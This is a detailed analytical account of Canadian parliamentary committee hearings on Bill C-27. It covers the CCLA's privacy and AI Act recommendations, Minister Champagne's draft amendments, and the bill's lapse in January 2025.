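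When asked about impact assessments, Konikoff called them a "good first step" for systems that gather a high volume of data. Volume alone is a poor test, since a small database of faces may be more dangerous than a large one of shoe sizes. Vivek Krishnamurthy, a law professor who testified on 26 October, had suggested requiring assessments wherever the risk to privacy was high, which would have fitted Konikoff's argument about biometrics better.

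Iqwinder Gaheer, a Liberal, defended section 18 in an exchange with John Lawford, PIAC's executive director. Gaheer read out its two conditions, on reasonable expectation and on influencing behaviour or decisions, and concluded that a company could not use the information against the individual. Lawford answered with the example of a coffee chain that tracks its customers and offers them a coupon for a latte. He said some people would welcome the coupon and others would find it creepy, but under an objective test nobody could refuse the tracking simply because it bothered them.

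Lawford was right about the loss of personal choice, but he picked a bad example. A coupon is meant to influence what someone buys, so the second condition would probably have ruled it out. Gaheer also went too far, because a company might use personal information to turn down a customer without trying to influence that customer, and the second condition would not have stopped that.

The safeguard also had a practical problem. OpenMedia's *Submission to INDU Committee Study of Bill C-27* (2023) asked how people could tell whether a company was using their data to influence them if they didn't know it had the data.

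Expert witnesses disagreed about the legitimate interest exception in subsection 18(3). McPhail, like CCLA, wanted to delete it. Therrien thought it could coexist with a fundamental right to privacy if the rest of the act protected that right properly. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, was more worried about implied consent, which the CPPA also allowed in some circumstances. She said companies could rely on it to avoid the conditions attached to legitimate interest. The bill called implied consent "not appropriate" for activities covered by the exception, but another Ottawa law professor, Michael Geist, noted that no penalty applied. CCLA's proposal to delete 18(3) without changing the rules on implied consent could therefore have pushed companies towards an option with fewer safeguards.

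### Contesting an automated decision

Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay of the Bloc Québécois observed that the bill let people ask for an explanation of an automated decision but, unlike Quebec's law, did not let them object to the use of the system or have the decision reviewed. Konikoff agreed that the bill should include such rights. He cited the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, and suggested it as a template for AIDA. His position was firmer than that of the brief, whose numbered list did not include opting out. The CPPA would have suited the right better, because it already contained the right to an explanation and the Privacy Commissioner would have enforced it. Andrey later pointed out that AIDA had no complaint mechanism.

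Savard-Tremblay then asked whether there was a body consumers could turn to if they wanted to contest a decision. Konikoff replied, "No. I don't think so." He was right in the sense that nobody would have had the power to reverse a decision simply because it was unfair or mistaken. But section 82 of the CPPA would have let an individual complain to the Privacy Commissioner about a breach of the act's privacy duties. If a bank refused to explain an automated loan decision, or had used data unlawfully to make it, the customer could have complained and the commissioner could have ordered the bank to comply. Andrey didn't mention the commissioner either, but his answer was more precise. He said that people could request information but could not appeal or get a human review.

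Savard-Tremblay next asked about applying the bill to both the public and private sectors. Konikoff had offered in his opening statement to expand on the exclusion of national security bodies, but here he said only that the bill did not go far enough and that CCLA had set out some possibilities.

### The tribunal

Gaheer asked Konikoff whether he supported the tribunal, given that CCLA wanted to end the minister's role in choosing its members. He cited Geist's view that a "properly constituted" tribunal could help. Konikoff called the question of his support "contested" and said the minister's role undermined any claim that the tribunal was independent. When Gaheer asked how he would do it differently, Konikoff replied that his job was to point out concerns and "not necessarily" to "reconstitute a legislative body".

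This was Konikoff's weakest answer, though an advocate doesn't have to draft the law. CCLA had asked to remove the minister from appointments, and Gaheer was in effect asking who would recommend members instead. Konikoff could have proposed an all-party committee, or endorsed Sai's suggestion, made earlier in the meeting, that the Privacy Commissioner impose penalties directly, with appeals to the Federal Court.

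Gaheer overstated Geist's enthusiasm for a tribunal. Geist had told the committee on 26 October that he was "okay with" one if the courts treated it as an expert body and deferred to it. Under PIPEDA, the Federal Court considers a case from the beginning, even after a long investigation by the commissioner, which gives companies an incentive to fight. Geist thought an expert tribunal might therefore get complainants a final, binding result sooner. Scassa replied that Parliament could change the court's procedure without creating a tribunal. She also feared the tribunal would disrupt joint investigations with provincial commissioners, since it could overturn the federal commissioner's findings but not theirs.

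The other main argument for the tribunal was fairness to the accused company. On 24 October David Fraser, a privacy lawyer at McInnes Cooper, said the commissioner should not be advocate, educator, police, judge and "executioner" all at once. He wanted an arm's-length body to decide both whether a company had broken the law and what penalty it should pay. But he said the Federal Court could fill that role, and worried that setting up a new body would delay the law by years. Adam Kardash, who appeared for the Canadian Anonymization Network, said he personally fully supported the tribunal because fines could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Department officials later defended it on similar grounds of "administrative fairness", according to openparliament.ca.

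Therrien disagreed. He knew of no other jurisdiction with a privacy tribunal like this one, and said that regulators elsewhere both investigated and imposed fines themselves. Lawford argued that companies would use the extra step to wear complainants down, and that people could not bring class actions until it was over. He first estimated the delay at two years and later at a year to a year and a half, basing the second figure solely on experience with the Competition Tribunal. Polsky objected that the tribunal might have only one privacy expert, but that was the rule in the earlier Bill C-11, and Bill C-27 required at least three.

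Fraser's concern about combining roles is serious when penalties are this large, but it supports independent review of penalties more than a new tribunal. An appeal to the Federal Court, with some deference to the commissioner's findings, would have addressed much of that concern.

### Starting again on AIDA

Van Bynen asked how long a fresh start would take when the law was already behind the technology. Konikoff said it was not his job to set a timeline. He said he wanted to start over on AIDA or separate it from the bill, but not to start over on the CPPA. Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG) said AIDA's regulations would not be ready until 2025 anyway, so the government could use the time to consult the public. But a new act would need regulations too, so a restart would probably have pushed the rules well beyond 2025.

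Ryan Williams, a Conservative, asked every witness to score AIDA out of ten. Konikoff answered first, rating it "south of five, if I'm being generous" and calling it a failure on both fundamental rights and privacy. McSorley gave it two, and Konikoff then changed his score to two. The scores are weak evidence of the act's quality because Williams set no criteria and the witnesses could hear each other's answers. The witnesses' proposals better show how much they disagreed.

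| Organization | Position on the CPPA | Position on AIDA | Score for AIDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Dais | Not covered in opening statement | Amend, with an independent commissioner and a wider definition of harm | 3 |
| CCLA | Amend | Scrap, reset or separate; otherwise rethink | Below 5, then 2 |
| OpenMedia | Amend and remove consent exceptions | Separate and hold a full public consultation | "Between a three and an undeciphered symbol" |
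| ICLMG | Delete two national security exceptions to consent | Withdraw | 2 |
| Privacy and Access Council | Reject as "bad law" | Separate from the bill | 1 to 1.5 |
| PIAC | Reject and keep PIPEDA | Reject | 1 from each of its two witnesses |

Konikoff was near the moderate end of the panel. Like Hatfield, he thought the proposed privacy law was worth fixing, while Lawford told members that consumers were "infinitely better protected" under PIPEDA. Andrey was the most willing to work with AIDA as it stood. He wanted the public to be able to complain to an independent commissioner, who could also audit companies before anything went wrong. Masse invited the panel to comment on making that commissioner an officer of Parliament, and Hatfield, Polsky and Andrey responded. Konikoff did not, although CCLA had recommended an independent regulator.

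The witnesses' agreement that AIDA was poor is weaker evidence than it looks, because all six organizations came from civil society or a university think tank, and four had signed the same letter. No company or business group was there to say what it would cost to seek fresh consent or have a system assessed. Polsky, a privacy adviser for more than 30 years, did know how assessments worked in practice, and said many organizations treated them as a box to tick. Lawford told Gaheer he knew of no innovation the existing law was stifling, but added that the Business Council might have said something different.

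Industry groups testified at other meetings. Two days earlier, the Canadian Marketing Association had urged Parliament to adopt the CPPA quickly. The Canadian Bankers Association also broadly supported it, but wanted at least two years to implement it and warned that some of its transparency rules could cause something like consent fatigue. On 2 November, Liberal members had to make the case for the bill themselves, with only a few minutes each.

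## How the minister responded and what happened to the proposals

Champagne is not known to have replied publicly to Konikoff or CCLA by name. CCLA and 44 other organizations and experts had signed OpenMedia's *Joint letter of concern regarding the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023), dated the day before Champagne testified to INDU. The signatories told him they looked forward to his response. In a footnote, they cited CCLA's brief for the argument that neither the CPPA nor AIDA recognized privacy as a fundamental human right.

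Champagne sent the committee two letters with draft amendments that autumn, and he didn't mention the CCLA or Konikoff in either. He wrote about feedback from "stakeholders", so Champagne's testimony and drafts are best read as a response to the bill's critics in general.

### Champagne's testimony

On 26 September 2023 Champagne promised eight amendments. Three on privacy would recognize a fundamental right to privacy, strengthen protection for children, and give the Privacy Commissioner more freedom to settle cases by agreement. The other five, to AIDA, would define classes of high-impact system, add duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, separate developers' duties from operators', strengthen the AI and Data Commissioner, and bring key definitions closer to those used in Europe and by the OECD.

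According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 086* (2023), Champagne said his office and department had held more than 300 meetings about the bill with academics, businesses and civil society. Bernard Généreux, a Conservative, replied that the government had consulted none of the people he had spoken to. Champagne didn't break down the meetings by group or date. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't address the joint letter's complaint that there had been no public consultation.

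Perkins asked whether a person's privacy should take priority over a company's need for data. Champagne said that recognizing privacy as a fundamental right reflected that priority. Perkins then argued, much as CCLA had, that the legitimate interest exception let companies regulate themselves. He said it gave them a legal defence for using data in ways that harmed people.

Champagne called the exception very limited and gave two examples. An online shop has to give a customer's address to a delivery service, and someone who buys a watch to measure their pulse won't want to consent to every reading. Neither example shows why the bill needed subsection 18(3). The separate exception for supplying a requested product would normally have covered the watch, and section 18 did not cover disclosing an address to a courier. Perkins objected more simply that customers agree to delivery when they sign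 up.

Ryan Williams asked whether Champagne would support a clearer definition of legitimate interest, closer to the GDPR's. Champagne said he would consider one, but his drafts did not include one.

### Why members demanded the wording

Masse objected on practical grounds to hearing about amendments without seeing them. INDU had asked witnesses to submit their proposals before appearing, and those witnesses would now have to respond to a speech. Lawyers and parliamentary analysts also needed time to study the text. Masse recalled that on an earlier bill, the Liberal chair had ruled the government's own amendments out of order. Généreux asked Champagne whether he had written the amendments on a paper napkin, and pointed out that the Privacy Commissioner was due to testify two days later on changes that nobody on the committee had read.

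After the committee ordered the drafts, Minister Champagne sent an overview on 3 October. On 17 October, members asked for the full text of the privacy drafts and agreed to wait for the AI drafts until their hearings turned to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). They therefore had the privacy drafts, but not the AIDA drafts, 13 days before Konikoff testified.

### The privacy drafts

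The motions that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada sent on 20 October would have added a line to the bill's preamble calling privacy "a fundamental right in Canada" and inserted the word "fundamental" into section 5 of the CPPA. Like CCLA's own proposal, the change to section 5 would have left the needs of organizations in the same sentence as the right to privacy.

For minors, the government proposed another line in the preamble and a change to the section 12 test. Anyone judging whether a company's purposes were appropriate would have had to consider whether the information was sensitive because it related to a minor. The same motion would have expanded the list of factors to include "all relevant factors." CCLA had wanted to delete three of the five factors. The government's approach was better for privacy because it kept every ground on which a company could fail the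 test and allowed for more.

The remaining motions concerned compliance agreements, in which a company settles a case with the commissioner. Under them, the commissioner could have made an agreement even after starting a formal inquiry, and could have required a payment. The inquiry would have paused during negotiations and ended if they succeeded. Anyone the company had harmed could still have sued, unless the agreement already provided damages for that loss.

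Champagne had compared these agreements to plea bargains and expected them to resolve most cases without the tribunal. That would have made the tribunal less important, but it would not have addressed CCLA's concerns about who chose the tribunal's members and when it could sit in private.

### The AI drafts

The AIDA motions of 28 November were much more extensive. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada proposed that a system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell into one of seven classes:

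- decisions about employment
- decisions about who gets a service, at what price and in what order
- using biometric information to identify people, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind
- moderating or ranking content on online platforms
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- helping police to enforce the law.

This answered CCLA's complaint about the missing definition. Cabinet could still have added, changed or deleted a class by regulation. It would have had to consider the effects on society and on rights in international human rights treaties, and whether another law already regulated the use adequately.

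The list would have classed Clearview AI's software, an example in CCLA's brief, as high-impact because it identified people from their faces and police used it. The list would probably not have covered another of the brief's examples, Cadillac Fairview's mall cameras. They estimated shoppers' age and gender, which is neither identifying someone nor assessing their behaviour or state of mind.

The drafts replaced the self-assessment in section 7 with a process in which the company would still have judged first whether its system was high-impact. The AI and Data Commissioner could have demanded that assessment and would then have had to say in writing whether they agreed. This would have been a real check, though weaker than the outside assessor CCLA wanted. The drafts also dropped the express duty to carry out the assessment, so a company that decided its system was not high-impact might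 have had little record of its reasoning to give the commissioner.

The government did propose that, before releasing a general-purpose system, a company would need a qualified third party to assess whether it had met its duties. A company selling software to screen job applicants would not have needed this assessment, even though hiring was the first class on the list.

The commissioner would have gained powers to conduct audits, enter business premises and test systems. If the minister asked for an audit without reasonable grounds, the commissioner would have had to refuse and explain why in writing. But the commissioner would still have worked inside Champagne's department. The minister would have kept the power to order a company to fix or shut down a system, and would have exercised the commissioner's powers while the post was vacant. CCLA's objection to one minister both promoting and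 policing the industry therefore still applied.

### Harm, bias and national security

The government did not change AIDA's definition of harm. In its explanatory notes, it acknowledged that biometric systems carry "significant privacy risks", but loss of privacy still did not count as harm. Before releasing a high-impact system, a company would have had to assess the system's "adverse impacts", a broader term than "harm", but would have had to take measures only against "harm or biased output". It could therefore have identified a serious loss of privacy without having an express duty to reduce it.

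The definition of biased output also kept the words "without justification", and cabinet kept the power to define them. The government did not refer to the defences in the Canadian Human Rights Act, although its notes presented that act as the foundation of AIDA's approach to equality.

Nothing changed for the defence minister or the intelligence agencies. The government argued that federal institutions already had stricter obligations under the Charter and followed a Treasury Board directive on automated decisions. It added that AIDA would cover companies selling high-impact systems to police, courts or health authorities. Clearview AI would have had to assess and test its product before selling it in Canada, but the RCMP would have had no duties under AIDA when using it. The directive is a weak substitute for legislation because the government can change it without Parliament's approval.

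### The recommendations compared

In the table, "partly met" means that the government drafted some of the change CCLA wanted.

| No. | Result | What the government drafted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Met | A fundamental right to privacy in the preamble and CPPA s. 5 |
| 2, 3 | Not met | No list of examples of personal information or category of sensitive information |
| 4–6 | Not met | All five factors in CPPA s. 12 kept |
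| 7, 8 | Not met | Both exceptions to consent kept |
| 9 | Not met | Cabinet's power to permit re-identification kept |
| 10 | Not met | No change to appointments, private hearings or appeals |
| 11 | Not met | No mention of privacy in AIDA's purpose clause |
| 12, 13 | Not met | Definition of harm unchanged |
| 14, 16 | Not met | "Without justification" and cabinet's power to define it kept |
| 15 | Partly met | Seven high-impact classes, but no "unacceptable" category |
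| 17 | Partly met | A stronger commissioner, still inside the department |
| 18 | Partly met | Companies classify their own systems, but the commissioner can check |
| 19 | Partly met | Public descriptions of publicly available general-purpose systems; notice when people might mistake an AI system for a human |
| 20–22 | Not met | National security exclusion and private-sector scope kept |
| 23 | Partly met | A published annual report, but no parliamentary review |

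The government fully met one of CCLA's recommendations, partly met five and did not meet seventeen. The count makes the response look slightly worse than it was, because some of CCLA's proposals would have weakened the bill. On privacy, though, the government accepted the statement of principle but kept every exception to consent that CCLA had challenged.

Even the amendments that match CCLA's proposals are poor evidence that CCLA influenced the drafts. The Privacy Commissioner had asked for recognition of a fundamental right in April 2023, five months before CCLA finished its brief, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #116 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Champagne said he had made amendments based on the commissioner's requests. He also wrote that the most consistent feedback he had received on AIDA, from both stakeholders and parliamentarians, was a call for more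 clarity.

### CCLA's reaction

CCLA was not satisfied. *Civil liberties groups express fundamental rights concerns over proposed AI legislation* (Khan, 2023) reported that on the day Konikoff testified, CCLA joined other groups at an event where they said the government's proposals missed many of their concerns about AI. The groups had not yet seen the AIDA text, but CCLA did not change its mind after Champagne released it. About two weeks after the release, CCLA signed an open letter asking INDU to split AIDA from the bill and send it for full public consultation. In its announcement, *Advocates urge full public consultation on controversial AI legislation*, ICLMG complained that 38 pages of amendments had arrived after many witnesses had already testified.

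The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) also signed the joint letter of 24 April 2024, ICLMG's *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back for meaningful public consultation* (2024). Konikoff signed separately as an individual, with the University of Toronto as his affiliation. The signatories asked Champagne to withdraw AIDA, consult widely and reintroduce it in revised form. They cited the Assembly of First Nations' objection that the government had not consulted First Nations on a nation-to-nation basis, and the Canadian Chamber of Commerce's call for more consultation. On its website, CCLA called AIDA "a disaster for privacy and human rights".

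CCLA had already asked, in the letter of September 2023, for AIDA to be removed from the bill, with major amendments as second best. The 2024 letter shows how widely people disliked the process, since its signatories included rights groups, a marketing association and the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank. But they said their substantive concerns varied, so their signatures don't show support for CCLA's particular amendments.

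### Clause-by-clause

INDU began voting on amendments on 8 April 2024. Clause 2, which contained the whole CPPA, had 156 of them. The first was a technical government change involving a schedule, and it passed by six votes to five.

Brad Vis then moved an amendment to add a preamble to the CPPA itself that would recognize a fundamental right to privacy and the best interests of minors. He quoted Konikoff's testimony that the bill put fundamental rights "in second place, behind commercial interests". This is the clearest known use of CCLA's work during clause-by-clause, though Vis quoted from the hearing and not the brief. He relied much more on the Privacy Commissioner, whom he credited with recommending the change.

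Konikoff had asked for the right in both the CPPA and AIDA. When Perkins asked, Mark Schaan, a senior department official, confirmed that Vis's preamble would affect only the CPPA, according to openparliament.ca. He added that the bill's existing preamble would not be part of the new privacy act once Parliament passed the bill, although courts could still consult it. The government's proposed addition to that preamble therefore carried less legal weight than its one-word change to section 5.

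CCLA came closer to getting what it wanted on sensitive information. Vis proposed a definition that listed particular kinds of data. According to openparliament.ca, an official warned on 6 May that anything on the list would automatically be sensitive, so companies could not rely on implied consent to use it. Another official said the Privacy Commissioner preferred a definition based on context.

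Members compromised on the definition. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) for 22 May record an 11–0 vote to base it on whether people generally have "a high expectation of privacy" in the information. The examples that followed covered all eight of CCLA's categories, including biometric data. However, members changed "includes" to "may include", which made the list less automatic than CCLA had wanted. The biometric example also covered only data that "can uniquely identify" someone, so Cadillac Fairview's argument about its numerical records could still be made.

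At the same meeting, Williams moved to abolish the tribunal and let the Privacy Commissioner impose penalties directly. This went further than CCLA's request for changes to how the tribunal worked. The motion would have removed the minister's role in choosing who imposed penalties, but companies could have sought only judicial review of the commissioner's decisions, not the full appeal CCLA wanted. Williams's text also barred courts from ordering the commissioner to pay a company's costs. He and Masse had raised this concern with Champagne in September, after the Competition Tribunal ordered the Competition Bureau to pay Rogers about $13 million.

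INDU members were debating that amendment on 27 May and had still not finished with it four months later. On 23 September they agreed to set the bill aside for two weeks to study credit cards and return to it on 21 October, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024). They spent much of that day's meeting on an unrelated motion about a federal technology fund.

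On 26 September the chair welcomed the department's officials and said he had little hope that anyone would ask them a question. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 136* (2024) shows that members discussed Bill C-27 for less than five minutes. Masse suggested waiting for the government's revised position on the tribunal, and Perkins took the opportunity to move a motion about electric vehicle subsidies. The committee was still on clause 2 of the bill and had not reached AIDA, which was in clause 39.

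### The end of the bill

Bill C-27 died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. INDU had never sent an amended version back to the House, so the definition of sensitive information was lost too, despite the unanimous vote. PIPEDA remained in force, and the private sector had no equivalent of AIDA.

After the general election of April 2025, the bill could no longer be revived at the stage where it had stopped, so any replacement would have to start as a new bill. The committee's records on Bill C-27 predate that election, so they cannot show whether a later privacy or AI bill took up CCLA's points.
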